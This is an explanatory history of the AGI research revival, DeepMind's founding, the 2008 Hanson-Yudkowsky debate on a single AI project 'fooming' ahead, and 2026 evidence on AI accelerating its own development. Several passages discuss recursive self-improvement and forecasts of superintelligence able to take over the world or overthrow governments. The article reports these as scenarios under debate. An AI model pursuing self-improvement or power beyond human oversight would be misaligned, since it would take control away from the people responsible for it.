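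Goertzel thought the workshop was probably the first large-scale "collision" between academic AI researchers and radical futurists, and he was struck by how little separated them. Many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they usually admitted to their colleagues. A blogger who compared the workshop with a Singularity conference a week earlier was less impressed, complaining in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* (2006) that most of the thinkers worked alone, without a shared vocabulary (the Singularity theorists were worse in this respect), and that theorists were biased against action. Goertzel and Wang did try to address the isolation with a chapter in the workshop's proceedings that compares four of the designs, including NARS and Novamente.

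That July, five of the ten men who had attended the 1956 workshop, including McCarthy and Minsky, returned to Dartmouth for its fiftieth anniversary. DARPA gave $200,000, partly for a report on which of the original problems had turned out easier or harder than expected. The speakers came from both camps. Kurzweil explained why he was confident that a machine would pass Turing's test within 25 years, and Hall presented his analysis of the bootstrap fallacy. Eugene Charniak explained why research on language had become statistical, and Geoffrey Hinton spoke about neural networks. Charniak's and Hinton's subjects mattered most for the language models of the 2020s, though neither talk was advertised as about general intelligence.

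In April 2007 Goertzel announced a full conference, which he hoped would play a major role in "crystallizing AGI as a coherent and critical field of research" (Goertzel, 2007, *ANNOUNCEMENT*). The organisers particularly wanted projects with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan and some concrete results, but would also accept good theoretical papers and earlier-stage work. *CFP* (Klein, 2007) listed the sponsors and a programme committee of about forty people, including Lenat, Hutter, Schmidhuber, and researchers from Intel, IBM and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The attendance figure of 100 comes from the press release reprinted in *Taking A.I. To The Next Level* (2008), not from a headcount.

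The conference, known as AGI-08, covered a broad range of work. John Laird described extensions to Soar, and John Pollock described OSCAR, a reasoning system he had developed over many years. Sergey Pankov presented a computable approximation to AIXI, Goertzel's team described teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life, and Ronald Arkin spoke on building ethical limits into military robots. A panel discussed how to bring about "the coming AGI renaissance". There were 32 full-length papers and nine short position statements, and none of their titles mentions training a large neural network to predict text. The closest is probably Brian Milch's proposal to reach AGI through large-scale statistical learning from several kinds of data.

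The conference series grew quickly. In *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel reported that the organisers accepted about two-thirds of the 67 submissions in 2009, 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. A journal edited by Wang followed that December, and the AGI Society in 2011. A report quoted in Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* described less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" and more of a sense of normal science. Goertzel wrote that report, so it is not a neutral account, but by then Google, an ambitious company, had agreed to host the conference.

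### Support and scorn

Nilsson gave the new field a useful endorsement in 2005 with *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, an article in AAAI's magazine. He argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. He thought researchers should build a system with modest built-in abilities and teach it to do any of thousands of jobs, as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than automate one job at a time.

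In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted full human-level intelligence as the field's practical goal. When they met in Knoxville, Tennessee, in 2009 to draw up a road map, they found that they agreed on neither a starting point nor a goal. There were nearly as many designs as researchers, and they considered the lack of a common framework for comparing results the greatest obstacle to progress. The starting point was harder to choose than the goal. They decided to follow human mental development from birth, and arranged test scenarios along the path to adulthood. They also required that a system take on new tasks without reprogramming. IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would not have met this requirement, because moving it to insurance work would have taken substantial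 reprogramming.

Other established scientists were unconvinced. Douglas Hofstadter, whose books had drawn many people into AI, doubted that AGI was near. So did Gordon Moore, whose law the optimists relied on to predict when it would arrive. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers convened by AAAI's president expressed general scepticism about an intelligence explosion. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article in *Skeptic* magazine, Kassan called the whole quest for AI futile.

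In the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections. Some critics held that AGI was impossible, and others that existing AI research already covered it. The objection that special-purpose systems work better was harder to dismiss because, as Wang accepted, they did work better in 2006.

An episode of Google DeepMind's podcast introduces Legg as someone who was talking about AGI when people considered it, in his words, the "lunatic fringe". This fits Goertzel's observation that academics kept quiet about their interest, but the stigma was not complete. AAAI let the Memphis conference use its name. Professors with secure reputations, such as Laird, Winston and Nilsson, could say openly that they wanted human-level AI because they had less to lose than a doctoral student or the founder of a small company.

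### Legg's path to DeepMind

Legg had worked at more of the revival's projects than almost anyone else. After Webmind closed, he worked for Voss at Adaptive A.I. and then did his doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA. As a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer. In 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman.

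Shortly before that, Legg had described a different organisation, which would act like a venture capital company for AGI, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team began to make serious progress, and then the priority would be to make that team's design as safe as possible. DeepMind instead became a single company, but it pursued several lines of research at once.

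In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. An article carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him stalling before the word "AGI" as he said he would talk about approaches to building it. Thiel, the institute's largest donor in 2007, became one of DeepMind's first investors. The company therefore took its stated aim, part of its founding team and some of its early money from the revival.

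DeepMind took little from the revival's designs. Around that time, Legg was asked what real progress would look like, and he described a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it perceived. By 2015 DeepMind had a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score, using the same settings for each game. Voss had wanted to demonstrate a similar ability, with one engine learning different tasks without task-specific programming, but DeepMind's program had to learn each game from scratch. The program was a neural network trained by backpropagation, with nothing recognisable from Webmind's network of agents or Voss's store of patterns.

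AIXI was a partial exception. Like AIXI, the Atari program was designed to maximise a reward in an unknown environment. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also scores an agent across many environments, as the Atari tests did. David Silver and Joel Veness, who had helped build the small working version of AIXI, also helped write the Atari program. They kept AIXI's way of stating the problem, but the solution came from mainstream research on neural networks and learning from reward, which most of the revival's builders had considered too narrow.

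Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Legg is now its chief AGI scientist. He has also tried to define AGI, the term he proposed, more precisely. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also make exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

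### The quarrel over the inheritance

After the largest technology companies adopted AGI as their aim, critics began to examine where the goal came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced it to overlapping movements including transhumanism, Extropianism and longtermism. They argued that these movements inherited attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics, above all the wish to replace humanity with something better, and that this inheritance explains why so many people treat AGI as an obvious goal.

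The transhumanists supplied much of the revival's money, urgency and talk of superintelligence, but not its basic aim. Yudkowsky met his first collaborators on the Extropians' mailing list, and Goertzel himself described the Bethesda workshop as a meeting of academics with radical futurists. The papers at a workshop after the Memphis conference included Hall's *Engineering Utopia* and de Garis's *The Artilect War*. But Nilsson, Laird and Winston did not get their goal from the Extropians. McCarthy and Minsky had proposed it in 1955, and to many researchers, Wang writes, AGI is simply the original AI with a "G" added to distinguish it from work on specific problems.

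Bad origins would also not make the goal itself bad. Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, but nobody can properly test the safety of one that is supposed to do everything. Wang replies that AGI only ever meant having the potential to learn to solve every problem, not already being able to. This answers the charge that the goal is absurd, but it makes testing harder, because what such a system can do depends on what it has learned since the test.

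In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues objected to the term for reasons other than eugenics: it creates an illusion of agreement, encourages bad science, and lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with more people from outside computer science. The 2012 road map supports their point about the lack of agreement, since its contributors could not agree on a goal without help from Nilsson.

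Defenders disagree about how much the vagueness matters. Wang reports that some call it "a feature, not a bug" and argue that AGI already exists. He regards all such announcements as personal opinions while there is no accepted measure, and complains that the public now treats "AGI" and "large language model" as synonyms. He still wants AGI research to go faster, because he thinks studying AGI is the way to solve its safety problems. Nilsson's standard of paid work is more exact than most, and people could check it job by job. But it counts a machine as more intelligent the more human workers it could replace, a choice that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would want people to debate openly.

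## The 2008 debate on whether one team could pull ahead

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about whether the first team to build a general intelligence could leave everyone else behind. They wrote dozens of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, which MIRI later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for something that takes off very suddenly. In the scenario under debate, as the mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarised it, each AI builds a smarter one until, within weeks or even hours, the latest can take over the world.

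Both men thought machines might one day make the economy grow far faster than it ever had. They disagreed about whether that growth would happen across the whole economy or inside a single project.

### Hanson's imaginary toolmaker

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, which may then help improve the originals. A better lathe cuts better screws, for example, and better screws make a more accurate lathe. UberTool would find a set of tools that improved one another unusually fast, keep the best versions to itself, and continue until its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them that such a company had even a tiny chance.

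Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The doubling time had fallen by a factor of about 250 and then by about 67. Another fall of similar size would cut it from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. In the earlier transitions, farmers and manufacturers had learned from their neighbours, and no single village or factory had taken over the world. Hanson expected many people to share in the next burst of growth too, because information had become much easier to copy.

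Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, a Californian engineer who in 1962 published a plan for using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build still better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Few teams have been so far ahead in such a useful technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate as a large community builds and uses them.

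A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart had "pretty much" succeeded. Engineers need existing computers to design new chips, so the computing industry is a set of tools that improve one another. This is a good argument that such feedback is powerful, but it also supports Hanson's position, because the gains went to an entire industry and most of its customers.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win makes the next easier. It tends to be smaller when rivals can see what the leader is doing, use the same standards, or supply one another with parts. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this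 explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of human toolmakers.

### Yudkowsky's precedent

Yudkowsky thought farming was the wrong comparison. He asked why an invention much larger than farming should not have larger effects too. His precedent was the human brain. Human ancestors were one kind of ape among several, with brains that differed from the others' in size and organisation, and their descendants now decide whether the others survive. Chimpanzees could not copy the improvement. An observer who had watched only natural selection up to that point would have had no example of a species pulling so far ahead.

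Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example in a post titled *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He argued that the mouse helped with a small part of the team's work, while unchanged human brains did the rest. If a tool makes a tenth of a job effortless, output rises by only 11 percent, and the same people still have to invent the next tool. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the part that does most of the inventing. He was applying the idea of strong self-improvement from his 2002 paper to competition between teams.

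Yudkowsky also gave more weight to deep insights, meaning knowledge that makes many problems easier at once. One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated in advance how many layers it needed. On the day it started, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If that number had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away. A few people who understood the theory had produced a sudden change with materials that had looked much the same the day before.

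Hanson thought a mind's abilities depended more on what it knew than on a clever design. In *I Heart Cyc*, he praised Lenat for recognising how much knowledge an intelligent system needs. He argued that a system with a superior architecture would still start out knowing little, and that a rival with a worse architecture could beat it by sharing data and components with other projects. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could share so easily. He argued that people can exchange ideas because their brains are alike, but a concept inside one AI might be meaningless to another with a different design.

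### Disagreement about method

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to settle these questions. Psychologists have found that students predict more accurately when they will finish a thesis if they look at how long earlier students took and ignore the details of their own plans. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky accepted this for theses but said the method would not work for something with no earlier cases. He argued that people had to predict what a self-improving AI would do by reasoning from how it would work, though he allowed that this could support only loose, qualitative predictions.

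Hanson replied in *Test Near, Apply Far* that concepts such as recursivity should first be shown to work on ordinary subjects with plenty of data. Economists had studied the growth of firms, industries and countries for decades, and he wanted Yudkowsky to show that recursivity explained something about that growth. Yudkowsky answered that many concepts fit the same past events but predict different futures, so success on old data would not identify the right one.

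Yudkowsky's answer also applies to Hanson's forecast, which rests on only two changes in the rate of growth. But Hanson had good reason to ask for tests, because a concept chosen to explain why brains succeeded and Engelbart failed will fit both cases, and Yudkowsky had no third case to test it on.

The two men never reached agreement. Dai and Crowley's encyclopedia entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, records an in-person rematch at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. When the book of the debate came out, a blog post at Econlib (2013) supported Hanson's view of how superintelligence would arrive, if it did, but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

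### The growth equation

Hanson had wanted something closer to an economist's model. Yudkowsky moved in that direction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that the book reprints. He called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its thinking to develop better algorithms, faster computers or larger brains. He looked for evidence in human evolution, the history of chip-making and the progress of chess programs. He thought this evidence favoured an intelligence explosion, but he presented the report as the start of a research programme, not a finished model.

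A simple equation captures much of what is at stake. If *I* is a system's capability, *c* is a constant and *r* describes the returns, then

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*<sup>*r*</sup>

The left side is the rate at which capability grows. If *r* is less than 1, capability keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth. If *r* is greater than 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and the solution reaches infinity on a definite date. For a starting capability of 1, the solutions for three values of *r* are

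*r* = 0.5: *I* = (1 + *ct*/2)²

*r* = 1: *I* = e<sup>*ct*</sup>

*r* = 1.5: *I* = 1/(1 − *ct*/2)²

Suppose *c* is 0.2 per year, so that all three systems begin by growing at 20 percent a year.

| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.24 | 4.95 | 25 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

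No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so for *r* = 1.5 the equation must stop being true before the tenth year. A more practical difficulty is that after one year, shown in the first row, the three systems are within about two percent of one another, and no existing test of AI is precise enough to tell them apart.

The equation also shows when one team can pull ahead. If a rival starts four months after the leader and follows the same equation, the leader is 7 percent ahead at that point in all three cases. After 9.9 years, the lead has shrunk to 3 percent if *r* is 0.5 and is still 7 percent if *r* is 1. If *r* is 1.5, the leader is almost 19 times as capable as the rival. Assuming the rival copies nothing, a short head start therefore becomes decisive only with increasing returns, and only late in the process.

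Yudkowsky had used an example with even higher returns. Suppose that chips double in speed every 18 months, and that the engineers who design them are themselves programs running on the latest chips. The next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the whole infinite series takes

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

This is the same equation with *r* = 2. It assumes that everything involved in making chips speeds up with the engineers. A factory that takes three months to produce a chip would end the series after a few doublings.

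In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would require just the right law of diminishing returns. With slightly less feedback the AI would get stuck, and with slightly more its abilities would shoot upwards. The equation only partly supports this, because any value of *r* from 0 to 1 produces gradual growth if *c* is small. To make the gradual cases rare, Yudkowsky also needed *c* to be large, and he justified this by the much greater speed of computers compared with people. With a large enough *c*, even exponential growth could transform the world within weeks.

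### Research returns and the computing bottleneck

Later researchers tried to estimate *r* from the history of software. Suppose that each doubling of the total research effort so far, *E*, doubles the efficiency of AI software *m* times, so that efficiency is proportional to *E*<sup>*m*</sup>. Once AIs do the research, on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many of them work at once. Research effort then accumulates at a rate proportional to efficiency:

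d*E*/d*t* = *c* × *E*<sup>*m*</sup>

This is the growth equation again, with *m* in place of *r*. If *m* is greater than 1, better software could produce an explosion without any new chips.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), by Ege Erdil and other researchers at Epoch AI, gives an estimate of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records, and above 1 for computer vision. Both estimates were highly uncertain, and neither was for research on general AI.

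The calculation also leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models, and a thousand times as many researchers can't run a thousand times as many tests on the same computers. If thinking and experiments are complements, like drivers and lorries, extra thinking without extra experiments soon becomes almost worthless. If they are substitutes, clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller tests. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is true in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on spending and staff at four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that the two are substitutes. When they allowed for frontier experiments becoming larger as models grow, the same data implied that they are complements.

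So the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, which suggests that researchers who test only small models can miss some of the most valuable ideas. Forecasts share the economists' uncertainty. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AIs automate the research, but that experts still disagree significantly.

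Between August and October 2026, METR staff studied research at Anthropic. They saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But their view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as they received more information, and they were not confident in the conclusion. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot use it to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two models.

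### How much research AI does in 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research as a whole. If coding used to be half of a researcher's job and the other half could not go faster, useful output would only double even if coding took no time, and there would be no reason to write more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In a standard economic model that weights the two halves equally, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

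Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. The calculation assumes that the new code is as useful and as concise as the old. One reader commented on Kwa's note that faster coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. METR's *Notes* also provide some direct evidence that quality matters. They report that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one benchmark.

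METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace relied partly on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

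Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, on average, they estimated the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. A large gain for individuals may also do much less for the company if everyone then waits for the same computers.

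People still direct the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a response carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the work but, according to METR, could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

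This is the third of four stages on Yudkowsky's 2002 scale for how developers and an AI share the work. At this stage, the AI does a significant part, but people supply nearly all the creative ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun had similar results. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the AI models' ideas usable in principle but found many not very original. The maintainer did praise one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. On tasks of that kind, the best models were better value than people only below a budget that METR put at no more than $3,300.

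This only partly resembles the 2002 paper. Yudkowsky had imagined a program that reads its own source code and rewrites its parts. A language model's abilities lie in billions of numbers that neither people nor the model can edit by hand. Models help write the software, choose the data and run the experiments that produce their successors. An AI can also change much of the code around a model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Laboratories can retrain the model itself, but that takes months and a great deal of computing, so each round of improvement is much slower than Yudkowsky had hoped.

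The tasks that models can do alone are also getting longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests are much tidier than real work, citing records of how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI, which show success on much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts had implied.

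Naam's objection is serious for anyone who extrapolates from the benchmarks. It is weaker against a doubled pace at Anthropic, since AI can speed up a project without finishing any large part of it unaided. But neither set of figures determines *r*. If the index rises in a straight line when capability grows exponentially, a steeper line implies that growth has sped up, as it would with *r* above 1. The steeper line could also reflect a one-time increase in the growth rate after good coding agents arrived. To tell the difference, METR would need to see the pace increase again, and sooner each time.

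### Rivals and costs

Anthropic's faster progress has not put its public models far ahead. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point lead equalled about four months of progress at the average pace of the previous two years. By 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The leading companies may have larger leads in private, because they use their best models internally before anyone else can test them. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

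So far, events have been closer to what Hanson predicted. Each company's AI helps it build the next one, as Yudkowsky expected, but its rivals get similar help from their own AIs. Information has also leaked freely. The transformer was an insight of the sort Yudkowsky had in mind, and Google's researchers published it in 2017 for everyone to use. Companies can even transfer what one AI has learned to another by training the second on text the first has written. Hanson was also right about the importance of knowledge.

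Hanson's forecast was wrong about the route to human-level machines. He expected them to come first from emulations, detailed copies of scanned human brains, and nobody has made one. Yudkowsky had rightly doubted that emulations would come first. A few general designs have also proved useful for a very wide range of work, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture better than Hanson's picture of many specialised tools. Today's close race is weak evidence about how the process will end. The debate was about what happens when AIs do most of the research themselves, and in the example with *r* at 1.5, a four-month lead was still worth only 14 percent after five years.

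The idea that a small team with little money might win has become very hard to defend. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, doubling about every five months.

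Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had a starting budget on the order of $300,000. In November 2026 *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about three million times as much. The sums are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's covers several years and will pay for serving customers as well as for research. Even one percent of it would be about $9 billion, roughly 450 times what Webmind Inc. raised.

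These costs support one part of Hanson's view and weaken another. They keep out the basement project he thought so unlikely to win, but they also limit the field to a handful of firms, so the broad community of toolmakers he described has a smaller part in the most important work. A company that pulled ahead now would have the resources of a large industry behind it.

### Forecasts in November 2026

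*Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) included an announcement that Jane Street would hold a new panel on the question in October 2026, fifteen years after the first. Two of the four speakers were Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. They also met on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the following month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough for governments to need a plan.

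The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that Patel expects AIs to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. One reader, who used AI in their own job and saw nothing of the kind, asked whether Patel had a "real job" in which he used it. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are held back by how poorly they learn on the job. He still thinks it naive to look at GPT-6 and assume it can do all office work.

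Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more alarmed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Such estimates are personal judgements, and experts can disagree even about what is happening now. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some observers took the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

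People who expected rapid change have also underestimated it. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another speaker on the Jane Street panel, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil predicts AIs that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
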